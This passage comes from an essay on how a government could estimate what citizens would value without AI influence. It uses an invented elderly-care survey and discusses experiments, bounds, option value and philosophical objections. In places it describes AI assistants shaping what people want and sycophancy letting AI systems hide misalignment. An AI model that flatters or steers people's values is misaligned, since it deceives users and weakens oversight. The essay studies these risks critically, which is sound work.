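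The historians may have been influenced too. In their main experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 240 British and American adults talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. Participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

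The change in ratings does not establish that talkie corrected an illusion. Many participants had asked it about race and the position of women, expecting shocking views, and may have drawn conclusions about kindness from the replies. The researchers measured the change within minutes and had no poll from the 1920s to check the new ratings against. For the government, the relevant result is that less than half an hour with a dated model noticeably changed people's picture of the past. A historian who used one every day to prepare for the archive might notice different things in the letters.

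### Cleaner records, older questions

The invented model of the care survey can include the age of a record. As before, s is the uncertainty about the assistants' shift. Let g stand for the gap between people's opinions and V, and for an old record let it also cover the difference between what the record is about and what the government wants to know. The government starts with an uncertainty of 15, and its uncertainty after reading a very large record is

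1 / √(1/15² + 1/(s² + g²)).

| What the government reads | s | g | Uncertainty about V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | – | 15.0 |
| Letters from before 1913 about duty to parents | 0 | 40 | 14.0 |
| A 1981 survey about family life | 0 | 25 | 12.9 |
| A survey about human carers from just before the assistants | 0 | 12 | 9.4 |
| This year's survey, with the shift fairly well known | 5 | 8 | 8.0 |
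| This year's survey, with the shift poorly known | 20 | 8 | 12.3 |

Once a record predates the influence, s is already zero, so choosing an even older record only makes g larger. I gave this year's survey a smaller g than the one from just before the assistants because today's citizens have seen care machines at work. With these numbers, the older survey is the better guide only if s is above about 9. The government can also use both surveys, which reduces the uncertainty to 6.6 if their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since neither group of citizens has had years to reflect.

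In the care example, the government happens to have earlier surveys that included the right question. But their average of 70 describes S. They give no evidence of the drop to 60 under P, because that drop comes from reactions to facts the respondents never heard.

The reasons people gave may help more than the number. News that machines now cause fewer bruises would probably have swayed a woman who wrote at the time that she feared them, as Maria did, but not one who wanted company for her mother. With enough letters that give reasons, the government could estimate how many of the earlier citizens P would sway, and in which direction, without asking anyone who has used an assistant. But it would still be guessing how each earlier citizen would have weighed the news.

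## Comparing people whom AI has influenced more and less

Old records are free of the assistants' influence, but the people who left them had barely seen a care machine. The government can instead question today's citizens and compare those the assistants have influenced more with those they have influenced less. *Exposure* means how much AI has influenced a person, directly or through other people.

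Comparing people can reveal AI's influence even if everyone has been exposed to AI. Similarly, a baker who salts every loaf can find out what salt does by doubling it in half of them, though he still won't know exactly how an unsalted loaf would taste.

Suppose two-thirds of the citizens use their assistants for ten hours a week and average 38 on the care scale. The other third use them for one hour and average 44, which gives the overall average of 40. If the extra nine hours caused the difference, they lowered people's answers by six points. At that rate, someone who never used an assistant would answer just under 45. But if the first few conversations have most of the effect, people with no exposure might answer 60 or 70, and the two groups would still average 38 and 44. The comparison also leaves out any influence that reached both groups equally, such as a popular television series,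 written with an assistant's help, that made care machines lovable.

### People who hardly use assistants

The extra nine hours may not have caused the difference. A retired nurse who distrusts screens probably preferred human carers before AI assistants existed. People who avoid assistants differ from people who use them in ways that the assistants didn't cause, which statisticians call *selection*.

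Earlier answers from the same people help show whether the assistants caused the gap. If the light users averaged 74 before the assistants and the heavy users 68, both groups have since fallen by 30 points, and the gap between them predates the assistants. If both started at 70, the heavy users have fallen by six points more, and the extra use may be the reason. This method, called *difference in differences*, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount had they used the assistants equally.

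In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) compared millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They measured each comment's slant by matching its phrases to speeches in Congress. After the release, liberal users posted more liberal comments and conservative users posted more conservative ones. The change was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side. It was concentrated among people who seldom commented, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI help.

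The frequent commenters' slant changed little, which makes them look less exposed to AI. But their comments became less hostile, as did comments that Wang and colleagues classified as written by humans. The researchers suggest that the forum's norms had shifted. If so, people who never used ChatGPT began to argue more politely because other people used it, and a comparison that counted them as unexposed would underestimate AI's effect. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer AI help from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. A comment that an AI helped to write may also be more partisan than its author.

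### Paying people to stop

Random assignment deals with selection. If a coin toss decides who gives up their assistant, the two groups will on average start with the same opinions, so a later difference between them can be attributed to giving up the assistant.

Researchers developed this method to study social media. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the American presidential election. They offered a random 27% of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week. The control group's short break made the two groups' experiences more alike, which reduced the risk that the groups would drop out at different rates or that participants would give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

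Leaving Facebook made people worse at recognizing recent news events, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. For comparison, college graduates did better than other people on the same questions by about half a standard deviation. Leaving either platform also reduced political participation, mostly online. But the gap between the two parties' supporters on eight political issues hardly changed, and the results ruled out an effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

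Other experiments from the same election, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, changed what people saw without removing the platform. According to the titles of two of the papers, reshared posts "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions" and like-minded sources are "prevalent but not polarizing". In the second, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

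Allcott and colleagues are cautious about concluding that social media had little influence on people's politics. Facebook showed invitations to 10.6 million people, but only about one in 530 ended up in the sample, and all of them were willing to leave Facebook for money. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced disagreement on issues by a tenth of a standard deviation. Perhaps a presidential election reaches people through so many channels that giving up one makes little difference.

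Small effects can also matter if they accumulate. In one of the largest experiments of its kind, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce hostility between the parties' supporters by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But that hostility has risen by only about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so an effect too small for the experiment to confirm would equal about a year and a half of the increase.

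The main weakness of paying individuals to abstain is that the people around them keep using AI. A citizen who gives up her assistant for six weeks still has dinner with her brother, who repeats what his assistant said about care machines, and she still reads a newspaper whose journalists use one. The experiment measures the effect of her own use while everyone else's stays the same. To capture more of the influence, the government could assign whole towns to abstain. If citizens who abstain alone move up by two points on the care scale, and citizens whose whole town abstains move up by seven, the other five points come from their neighbours' abstaining. This design would still miss the influence that reaches every town through national newspapers and television.

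### What the trials with AI have measured

Researchers have started to do the same with AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. They blocked 36 AI services in the participants' browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. They say they took AI away from users, instead of giving it to new ones, partly because the number of non-users keeps shrinking.

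Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group, even though most participants had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. The two-week group also met more people in person. In 7.7% of the responses about their social lives, people described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. That is probably good for them, but it makes it harder for a government to learn what they would think without AI, because those people may be passing on an assistant's advice.

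In the two-week group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. About four in five of those who finished in the two-week group had followed the rules completely. Zhao and colleagues did not ask about political attitudes or values.

Other trials come closer in some respects. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, followed nearly 1,000 people for 28 days, but they varied how people used ChatGPT and measured emotional well-being. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, measured political attitudes in an online experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults. People who had used generative AI expressed more support for progressive social policy than people who had not. However, a policy attitude expressed after a task in an online study is quite different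 from a lasting value.

Teng and colleagues measured something much more like a value. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to use a nine-point scale to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to make each person stricter about acts they had rated below five and more lenient about those they had rated above five. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and the high ones fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, both had moved slightly further.

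In both cases the chatbot pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate things a second time. The comparison ratings started near the middle on average, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule out drift as the explanation, but it would be safer to choose the direction of every push randomly. They also tested a chatbot instructed to persuade, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

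No published trial seems to have randomized ordinary access to AI assistants and then measured people's values. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment on political attitudes, in which some people would use a chatbot freely and others would use one instructed to present balanced perspectives. The experiment would test whether talking to a chatbot makes people more moderate, because it encourages them to deliberate, or pushes them further in the direction they already lean, because it agrees with them. Adding questions about values to such a trial would take little extra work.

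### When access disappears overnight

Governments occasionally block an AI service nationwide. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and the service returned on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Nobody had warning of the block, and the regulators were not responding to anything AI had done to the economy. A country that banned AI because its citizens had turned against it would be a poor comparison for its neighbours. A national block also affects people who would never volunteer for a study, and their friends lose access at the same time.

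Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT allows such a comparison only if people obeyed it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italians became more interested in tools for bypassing internet restrictions. They also found that programmers affiliated with an organization were about half as likely as before to release software in the first two working days of the ban. Their 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first and used a larger sample of more than 36,000 programmers and different measures of output. This time they found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones were about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two days. Code is far easier to count than values, yet the same researchers drew quite different conclusions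 from the same month. They also note that Italians could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot.

The bigger difficulty for a study of values is that people keep much of what they have absorbed from an assistant after it is blocked. Suppose the assistants have lowered the citizens' answers by 20 points, and 5% of that effect fades with each month without them. After a month-long block, the average would rise by only one point. A researcher could take this as evidence that the assistants had hardly influenced anyone, when the rise is small because the influence lasts.

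Withdrawal can have lasting effects too. In the nearly two months after the payments ended, people who had left Facebook for six weeks spent an average of 23% less time on it than the control group. In the ChatGPT trial, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and autonomous than the control group, but only at the follow-up two weeks later. A survey on the last day of a block would miss changes like these.

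Studying people when they first get access avoids part of the problem, because they haven't yet formed habits. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen internet users in China a way around censorship. Access alone did not make them seek out uncensored news. When the researchers also encouraged them to read it, both their knowledge and their political beliefs changed. So the date an assistant became available can be a poor guide to when it began to influence anyone. In a country where nearly everybody already has an assistant, there are also few people left to study this way.

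### Panels with no AI in the room

Unlike these designs, a citizens' panel makes people think harder about elderly care. Its organizers can keep AI out of the panel by having people write the briefings, moderate the discussions and draft the conclusions. Comparing its conclusions with those of similar panels that have an AI mediator would show the mediator's effect. But keeping AI out of the procedure, P, doesn't remove AI's influence on the people who go through it.

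Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, judged AI's influence against the results of panels without chatbots. The panels were four American deliberative polls on 65 policy proposals, held between 2019 and 2023. The researchers then had 4,088 people talk to one of six AI models, either about the same proposals or about travel.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations, while conversations about travel had no such pattern. This is some evidence that the models moved people partly by giving them considerations they would have met in a good discussion. But the spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened after the AI conversations, and only the polls brought supporters of the two parties closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been telling people what they wanted to hear,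 though they did not test this.

They also acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a panel's briefing, and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed too much in a few years. Organizers who want a current standard have to recruit current citizens, who will have spent years talking to assistants before the panel meets. A participant who is already fond of machines may let that affect how she weighs every item in a balanced briefing on care machines.

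The organizers can check for part of this by putting heavy and light users in separate rooms, so that neither group persuades the other, and giving both rooms the same briefing. Suppose the heavy users arrive at 38 and the light users at 44. If they leave at 52 and 53, deliberation has removed most of the difference between them, whatever caused it. If they leave at 47 and 53, the difference remains, and the organizers should be more worried about the views people arrived with. Even if both rooms ended at 53, any influence common to both groups could remain.

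### Systems that lean in opposite directions

Some designs vary the kind of AI that people use instead of the amount. Suppose one citizen discusses care for a month with an assistant that favours machines, then for a month with one that favours nurses, and another citizen does the reverse. If people average 58 after the first assistant and 62 after the second, and the two assistants pushed them in opposite directions, their average without either would lie between 58 and 62. Researchers call this use of sources with different faults *triangulation*. A judgment that people reach with both assistants is less likely to be the product of either one.

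The assistants must push people in opposite directions from where they would otherwise stand, not just differ from each other. Suppose people would have averaged 70 without either assistant, but both systems learned, from the same websites, that old people value independence above company, and so both push people down by about ten points. The answers are then 58 and 62, and the true figure is outside that range. As with the surveys and letters whose errors were correlated, agreement between sources is weak evidence if they share a mistake.

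*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes a suitably structured experiment in which participants used a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot in random order. But both chatbots ran on GPT 5.1, with different instructions and news sources, so the experiment can show which of a person's beliefs hold up under both left-wing and right-wing framing, but not which hold up under the influence of GPT 5.1 itself.

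Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six companies. Participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others, but the models changed people's opinions in very similar ways, with no significant differences overall. Earlier research had also found that the political biases of different models are highly correlated. However, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that chatbots differ politically, even within one family of models, and that a single model can lean in different directions on different issues. Opposed systems may therefore exist for some questions, but researchers have to look for them one question at a time.

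Repeated testing can show where models disagree. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study in which five chatbot configurations from three providers each judged the same 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms every day for 30 days in the autumn of 2026. A government could run the same kind of test on questions about elderly care and choose the two systems that disagree most, but it couldn't tell from the models' answers alone whether the truth lay between the two.

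A person can also keep a conviction while using both assistants because an earlier assistant instilled it. If a woman's old assistant praised care machines for five years, two months with new assistants may not change her mind in either direction.

### How much influence would change the answer

These designs estimate how much AI has influenced people. The government can also ask how much influence it would take to reverse a conclusion, which doesn't require assuming that exposed and unexposed people are alike.

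Suppose nobody in a neighbouring country knows which way the assistants lean. Its government asks a yes-or-no question about whether people, rather than machines, should do most of the care. Overall, 70% say yes. The assistants have influenced 60% of the population, and among the remaining 40%, 65% say yes.

Out of every 100 citizens, 40 are unexposed, and 26 of those say yes. Of the 60 exposed citizens, 44 say yes and 16 say no. If the assistants could have changed any number of those 60 answers, then without AI anywhere from none to all of the 60 might have said yes, and total support could have been anywhere from 26% to 86%. Statisticians call such limits *bounds*.

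The bounds narrow if the government can establish a limit on how many answers the assistants changed. If the assistants changed at most one in ten of the exposed citizens' answers, they changed at most six answers per 100 citizens, so support without AI is between 64% and 76%.

| What the government assumes | Support without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the exposed | 26% to 86% |
| AI changed at most one exposed answer in three | 50% to 86% |
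| AI changed at most one exposed answer in five | 58% to 82% |
| AI changed at most one exposed answer in ten | 64% to 76% |
| AI may have changed any number of exposed answers, but only toward machines | 70% to 86% |
| Without AI, the exposed would have answered like the unexposed | 65% |

For the majority to disappear, the assistants would have to have changed more than a third of the exposed answers from no to yes, after subtracting any they changed from yes to no. The government can therefore keep its conclusion without knowing the exact size of the influence, as long as it has good reason to think the net effect was smaller than a third.

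Experiments can suggest a reasonable limit but can't prove one. A single session with the opinionated writing assistant moved about 10% of people, but years of everyday use could move more or fewer. The direction of AI's influence may be easier to establish. If an audit showed that the assistants had only praised machines, and if people don't react against such praise, support without AI would be at least 70%, however persuasive the assistants were.

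All these figures assume that AI has not affected the unexposed 40%, which is unlikely because it can influence people indirectly through their friends and the newspapers they read. If AI changed up to one in twenty of the unexposed group's answers, as well as up to one in ten of the exposed group's, the range widens from 64–76% to 62–78%. If it could have changed any answer in either group, the range is 0% to 100%, and the survey provides no information about what opinion would be without AI.

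Even the narrowest of these ranges describes only what today's citizens would say without AI's influence. V may differ, because reflection could change their answers again. If reflection would change at most one answer in ten across the whole population, the range of 64% to 76% widens to 54% to 86%, which is still a majority for human carers. If it could change up to one in five, the lower limit falls to 44%, and a majority is no longer certain.

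## The argument that an idealized baseline is empty in practice

The government can say exactly what V is and still not know whether to hire carers. A critic might conclude that it will never know, and that V is therefore useless for judging what the assistants have done. The argument has four premises:

1. A standard can guide a choice only through justified beliefs about what it requires.
2. All the available evidence about V is AI-shaped.
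3. AI-shaped evidence justifies beliefs about V only if somebody can estimate how much AI has shaped it, or at least put a limit on that amount.
4. Making such an estimate requires evidence that is not AI-shaped.

If AI has shaped all the evidence about V, and estimating how it did so requires evidence it hasn't shaped, then nobody can make the estimate. Nobody would then have justified beliefs about V, so nobody could use V as a guide. The baseline would be *empty in practice*, meaning that the government couldn't use it to choose between the options it actually has. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the baseline has to reject at least one of them.

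This argument is a reconstruction that nobody seems to have defended in full. A commenter on *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* comes close, expecting people and AI systems to become so tightly coupled that it gets harder and harder to work out what people would have valued if the systems had never existed. But people might still be able to answer that question even as it gets harder.

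### Following a standard nobody fully knows

An official who reads "hire carers if V is above 50" still doesn't know whether to sign the order. Sepielli, in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, reports a common claim that supports the critic. People who are uncertain about the facts can't guide their actions by objective norms, such as "do whatever will in fact turn out best", and have to use subjective ones instead. Sepielli agrees, with some restrictions, but thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained why this is true.

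Ideal observer theories have long faced a similar complaint. In a discussion of Hume, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord wrote that people can't begin to anticipate an ideal observer's reactions, so appealing to one leaves them without a common standard. Kawall (2006) replies in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that such a theory explains what makes an action right and needn't be a method for deciding what to do. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child does the right thing without thinking about any observer. So people can meet a standard without consulting it, but the government wants to consult one.

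A standard can guide someone who doesn't know what it requires. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor named Jill has three drugs for a patient's skin condition. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug for him. Her standard is still what is best for the patient, and it guides her because she knows how much better or worse each possible result would be for him.

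In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano wants AI systems to treat idealized values in much the same way. He defines how good an action is as how good he would judge it after an idealized process of reflection. He doesn't know what he would conclude, but he expects an AI to behave sensibly given its own uncertainty about this. He prefers asking about actions to asking about whole possible worlds, because worlds are so vast that people might have to become very different to judge them. He adds that the reflecting person needs to be only as wise as the AI, since a consequence the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice.

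So it's plausible that a standard guides only through justified beliefs, but those beliefs can be about probabilities. Like Jill, who doesn't know which drug is the cure, the government can act on probabilities without knowing V.

### Keeping the colleges open

Suppose the government could close the colleges that train carers and leave nearly all care to machines. Rebuilding the colleges would take a generation, so the policy is in effect irreversible. It is worth +10 if V favours it and −20 if not. Alternatively, the government could rent machines for a few years and keep the colleges open, which is worth +2 either way. If p is the probability that V favours closing the colleges, the expected value of closing them is

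10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20.

This is more than 2 only if p is above 22/30, or about 0.73. A government that thinks there is a 70% chance that V favours closing the colleges should still keep them open, because its uncertainty about V gives it a reason to choose the reversible policy. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* points out that anyone can dye a white cloth black, but making it white again takes much more work.

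The critic can reply that p is AI-shaped too. Officials who took the survey result of 40 at face value would be almost certain that V is below 50, and they would close the colleges. The calculation makes a government cautious only if the government is uncertain whether V is below 50, and the assistants may have removed that uncertainty.

This is a serious reply, but the government can work out how far the assistants would have to have moved p to change the advice. Before it looked at any survey, its best guess for V was 55, with a standard deviation of 15. If a V below 50 supports closing the colleges, p is about 0.37. For p to pass 0.73, the best guess would have to be below about 41. The advice to keep the colleges open holds unless the assistants have moved the officials' best guess by more than about 14 points. That is quite possible, since the citizens' survey answers fell by 30, but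 the government now knows how large an influence to look for.

The assistants may also have affected the payoffs, since the −20 for wrongly closing the colleges is a value judgment. People who have grown used to machines may consider the loss of human carers a nuisance and score it at −5. Closing the colleges then requires only a p above 0.47, and a fall of less than 4 points in the best guess would be enough. An assistant could therefore get the colleges closed by making a mistake seem less serious, without much changing anyone's opinion about V.

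An official who trusts no source might suggest treating errors in each direction as equally likely, so that they cancel. Philosophers have considered this kind of reasoning when discussing James Lenman's argument against consequentialism, the view that the consequences of actions determine what people ought to do. Lenman argued that the theory can't guide people because they have no idea what the long-term effects of their actions will be. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves replies that some of this ignorance is harmless. If nobody has any reason to expect the unpredictable effects to be good rather than bad, people can reasonably treat the two as equally likely. Greaves distinguishes these simple cases from complex ones, in which there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

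The government knows that the assistants praised machines, so their influence probably lowered people's answers. It also knows that the citizens learned something about machines, which may have brought their answers closer to V. Treating errors in each direction as equally likely would ignore both facts.

Keeping the colleges open also does more good if somebody makes a better decision later. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a theorem about the value of refining one's values before choosing, which supports waiting if the extra years refine the citizens' values. But *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues, in discussing whether to colonize space, that leaving the decision to future decision-makers doesn't help if their preferences are very different from what people today would want on reflection.

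Suppose p is 0.5 and the government plans to hold a careful public deliberation in ten years. If the deliberation reveals what V is, the government can close the colleges when that is right, for +10, and otherwise keep renting machines, for +2, which averages +6. But if ten more years with the assistants lead the deliberation to recommend closing the colleges whatever V is, the average is −5, which is worse than renting machines forever. A government that fears this could pass a law that makes the colleges hard to close, but the law would also make them hard to close if closing them turned out to be right.

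### Touched or distorted

The premise that all available evidence about V is AI-shaped is false if taken strictly. The assistants did not influence the old letters or the citizens' condemnation of neglect. Defenders of the premise could reply that the letters don't mention today's care machines, so somebody alive now has to decide what the letters imply about them. The assistants may therefore still influence what the government concludes from the letters.

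That defence makes the premise more plausible, but only by letting "shaped" mean little more than "influenced". Influence doesn't necessarily distort evidence. Maria's assistant changed her answer by telling her something true. A historian who finds a letter because an assistant searched the catalogue doesn't have to measure the assistant's influence before she believes the letter. On this reading, the premise that AI-shaped evidence is useless without an estimate of the AI's influence is too demanding.

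If "shaped" means "distorted", that premise becomes much more plausible, but nobody has shown that all the evidence is distorted. The argument seems strong partly because readers can easily take "shaped" to mean "touched" in one premise and "distorted" in the next.

The critic might answer that the government can't tell which sources are distorted, so it should distrust everything that AI has touched. A shopper who knows that some tins on a shelf have gone bad, and can't tell which, has a reason to leave them all. But she would presumably take one if she learned that only one in ten thousand was bad. Like her, the government needs a rough idea of how common and how serious the problem is.

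### Whether sources need checking first

A survey reading of 40 is compatible with almost any V unless we can put some limit on the assistants' influence. This is the best reason to demand an estimate of that influence.

Kawall's defence of ideal observers suggests an objection. Many philosophers hold that people can know something if they form the belief by a reliable method, even if they can't prove that the method is reliable. Requiring them to know that they know leads to a regress, because they would then also have to know that they know that they know. People also don't have to occupy an ideal observer's position to predict its reactions, just as they can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation.

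Kawall also thinks that people can learn what ideal observers would approve of from moral exemplars, such as Dorothy Day, who founded a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. Her example helps answer the worry that an omniscient observer's view of a white lie might depend on facts as remote as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Day knew a great deal about poverty and gave no sign of considering such remote facts before she helped people. Kawall concludes that anyone who thinks more information would have changed her commitments has to explain why. Day died in 1980, so no AI assistant helped form those commitments. But her life is weaker evidence about whether to buy machines for old people than about whether to neglect them.

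Suppose reliability is enough for knowledge, and the governments of the two histories both trust what their citizens say about care. The government of the silent history may then know roughly what V is, because nothing has biased its citizens' views of machine care, while the government of the talking history may be just as confident and wrong. But knowing that reliability is enough doesn't help either government find out whether its citizens are reliable.

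So some beliefs about V can be justified without an estimate of the influence. People don't need one to believe that leaving an old man in a dirty bed is wrong according to V. Requiring an estimate is more reasonable when the government has a specific reason to suspect the assistants and the decision depends on answers they may have changed.

### Measuring the influence from inside

The argument assumes that only evidence free of AI's influence can show how large that influence is. This premise is intuitive, since a carpenter who thinks his ruler is too short can't find out by measuring the ruler against itself.

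Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require either group's answers to be free of influence. Suppose a coin toss decides which citizens use their assistants for extra hours, and this changes those citizens' answers by d. Write A for the shift that both groups had already undergone, and leave out noise. The difference between the groups' average answers is then

(V + A + d) − (V + A) = d.

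Both averages are AI-shaped, but the difference between them still measures the effect of the extra hours. Transcripts are an even simpler counterexample. A record of everything an assistant told people about care machines is thoroughly AI-shaped, yet it is some of the best evidence of which way the assistant pushed them. The premise rests on a confusion between evidence about V and evidence about the influence. A transcript provides very little evidence about V, but the government needs it only to learn about the influence.

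The critic has two good replies. The subtraction that removes V from the formula also removes A, the shift that both groups share. A trial therefore measures the marginal effect of additional use, and the government needs an assumption about how influence accumulates to get from d to A. It could assume that an hour of ordinary use never moved anyone more than three times as far as an hour in the trial. That would bound A, but the trial can't show that the assumption is true.

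The other reply is that the people who analyse the trial may have been influenced too. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that in the social sciences the observers and the observed are both human. In this trial, the analysts may use the same assistants as the citizens.

How much this matters depends on what the analysts have to judge. An analyst who loves care machines and one who hates them will get the same d if they agree on the method before they see the data. They may still disagree about whether a six-point change shows that people learned something or that the assistants wore them down, and mathematics won't settle that disagreement. Carroll and colleagues point out that the scores they gave Bob and his conspiracy theories could also fit a case where the influence seems desirable, such as Bob hating his first few runs and then coming to love running.

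The government can avoid judging how much of the influence was learning if it is willing to discard some evidence. Contamination is only part of the total influence, so if all influence moves answers in the same direction, any upper limit on the total also applies to the contamination. A cautious government could therefore treat every point of change as contamination, though this would discard what Maria learned about bruises.

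### Neurath's boat

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. They can never take it into dry dock, so they have to stand on some planks while they replace others. The critic demands the equivalent of a dry dock, a supply of evidence that AI has never influenced.

Other fields have managed without an unaffected baseline. Air bends starlight, so stars near the horizon look higher than they are, and astronomers learned to correct for this long before anyone could observe from space. They could compare low stars with stars overhead, whose light passes through less air, much as researchers could compare heavy and light users of assistants. But astronomers also worked out how the bending depends on the amount of air, so they could calculate where a star would appear with no air at all. Nobody has a comparable law for how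 years of conversation with assistants affect what people want for their parents.

The sailors also need some sound planks to stand on, and people who grew up with the assistants may have few convictions the assistants haven't influenced. A leak would alert the sailors to a bad plank, but the citizens could make their values consistent with one another without noticing that they had moved away from V.

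### Dummett and the man who was never in danger

The critic could claim, more radically, that if no evidence could ever show what V is, there may be no fact about V to discover.

Michael Dummett questioned whether people are entitled to assume that a statement is true or false when no possible evidence would show which. In one of his examples, a man called Jones dies without having faced danger. To call him brave is to say that he would have acted bravely in danger. If nothing anybody could have found out about Jones would settle this, Dummett doubted that we can insist he must have been either brave or not. V is a bit like Jones's courage, because the citizens of the chosen date never went through the idealization procedure.

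If facts about V required evidence that people have *now*, an assistant could abolish V by corrupting the last reliable source. Whether V had a value would depend on what the assistants had done to the archives, so V would no longer be metaphysically independent of AI's influence. This is hard to believe. If a widow wrote down how she wanted to spend her last years and her son burned the letter, it would still be true that she wanted to spend them that way.

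Dummett later softened his view of the past and allowed that a statement about it could be true if someone suitably placed at the time could have established it. A similar allowance would partly help with V. Researchers living at the chosen date could have given citizens the facts about care and a year to discuss them, then observed what they concluded, but they couldn't have given anyone a thousand years to reflect. So on this view there may be a fact about what the citizens would have concluded after a year but not after a thousand years.

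### Four ways a baseline can fail

"Empty in practice" could describe several situations that call for different responses.

| What is missing | In the care example | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact about V | Reasonable procedures give 44, 60 and 72, so nothing determines whether V is above 50 | Deciding which procedures to accept |
| Knowledge of V | V is 60, but the survey would fit 40 just as well | Evidence about the size of the assistants' influence |
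| A verdict on the decision | The government knows that V is between 45 and 65, but the threshold is 50 | A finer estimate, or a different set of options |
| A way to settle a dispute | The assistants' maker stands accused of misleading the citizens, and its own systems supply the evidence about V | Evidence that the maker doesn't control |

Knowing V more precisely doesn't always settle a decision. A government that knows only that V is between 52 and 95 knows enough to hire carers, because that whole range is on one side of the threshold. If it knew instead that V was between 49.5 and 50.5, it still couldn't say which side V was on. And if there is no fact about V on some point, even a complete record of everyone's thoughts won't provide one.

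A dispute can also remain open when the evidence is good. Suppose the assistants' maker claims that the citizens would have come to like machines anyway, once they had the facts. To prove it, the company publishes ten thousand interviews that its assistants conducted and summarized. The interviews may be accurate, and the company may even know it. But its critics can't verify this, so they can reasonably decline to accept the interviews as proof.

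Asking whether the citizens are satisfied won't settle the matter either, because a system can satisfy people by shaping what they want, as Kanwal and Tran argue. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, may let AI systems hide their misalignment. For example, an assistant that agrees with each citizen's complaints about care could leave all of them feeling well represented.

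The problem may grow as developers rely less on people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of 94 research papers, describes researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language models that judge other models. It warns that this could close off other ways for people to contest the values in these systems. If one AI system writes the test questions about elderly care and another grades the answers, a nurse who thinks both have overlooked what matters has no obvious way to object.

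Choosing a less demanding standard wouldn't end such disputes. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume preferred a "general point of view" that ordinary people can take up, and from which they consider how someone's character tends to affect the people around them. Kawall answers that people would also disagree about who had taken up that point of view correctly, and that it may be out of reach too, even if it is less demanding than an ideal observer's. He recommends giving all sides the same information and correcting for their biases as far as possible. This helps only if no single side controls the information.

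Courts have a partial answer to this. When a party to a lawsuit destroys documents, some courts let the jury infer that the documents would have hurt its case. A regulator could similarly warn the assistants' maker that the government will assume the assistants pushed citizens as far as the other evidence allows if the maker won't let outsiders examine its transcripts. Such a rule can decide who has to act without establishing what V is.

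### Coarse questions and fine ones

The same poor evidence about V can be enough to answer one question and useless for another. The critic misses this by treating V as something the government either has evidence about or doesn't. The earlier model of the survey of 400 people shows how the usefulness of the evidence depends on the question. As before, s is the government's uncertainty about how far the assistants have lowered the average answer.

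| What the government has | Probability that V is above 20 | Above 50 | Above 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
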